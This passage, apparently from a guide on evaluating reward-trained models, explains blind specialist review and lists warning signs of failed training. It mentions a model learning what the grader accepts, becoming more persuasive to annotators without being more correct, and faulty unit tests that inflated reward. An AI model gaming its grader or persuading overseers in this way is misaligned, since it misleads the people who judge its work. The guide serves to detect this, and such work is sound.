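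The developer should therefore have a specialist review the problems that either student appears to fail, without seeing which student gave which answer. Reviewing only the trained student's failures would give it an unfair advantage, because only that student would have answers wrongly marked as incorrect changed to correct. If the budget doesn't cover all these problems, a good place to start is with those where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key.

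### Warning signs

Some signs of failure appear before the final test, and others appear only when the developer looks beyond the average score.

| Sign | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| The training reward rises while accuracy on trusted problems stays flat | The student is learning what the grader accepts, or memorising the training answers |
| The annotator approves more answers but a specialist doesn't | The student has become more persuasive |
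| The student's reasoning gets shorter | It is giving answers it already preferred, with less work to support them |
| Accuracy on one try rises while accuracy over many tries falls | It repeats its favourite answers more often and finds fewer alternatives |

The reward can rise a lot without the student improving. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which faulty unit tests accepted some wrong programs. The training reward was 8.37 points higher as a result, but accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.20 points. The developer should therefore plot the reward together with accuracy on trusted problems that are not in the final test.

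Shorter reasoning is weaker evidence of a problem, because the student may only have dropped repetition. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, students trained on wrong labels wrote responses that were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter. If responses shorten by that much, a specialist should read some of them to check whether the missing steps were necessary.

The last sign is easy to miss because most tests give the student only one try at each problem. Suppose the untrained student has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems on any given try. Over 16 tries, it will almost certainly solve all ten at least once. After training, it always solves four and never solves the other six. Its score on one try has risen from 30% to 40%, while its score over 16 tries has fallen from nearly 100% to 40%. More reward training on those six problems can't restore the student's ability to solve them.

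Zhu and Kang saw a milder form of this when they trained a student on wrong labels. Their student trained on correct labels, however, beat the untrained one both on a single try and over many tries. To check for this effect, the developer can have the trained and untrained students answer each trusted problem 16 times. The answers must be hard to guess, because 16 random guesses at a question with four options will almost always include the right one.
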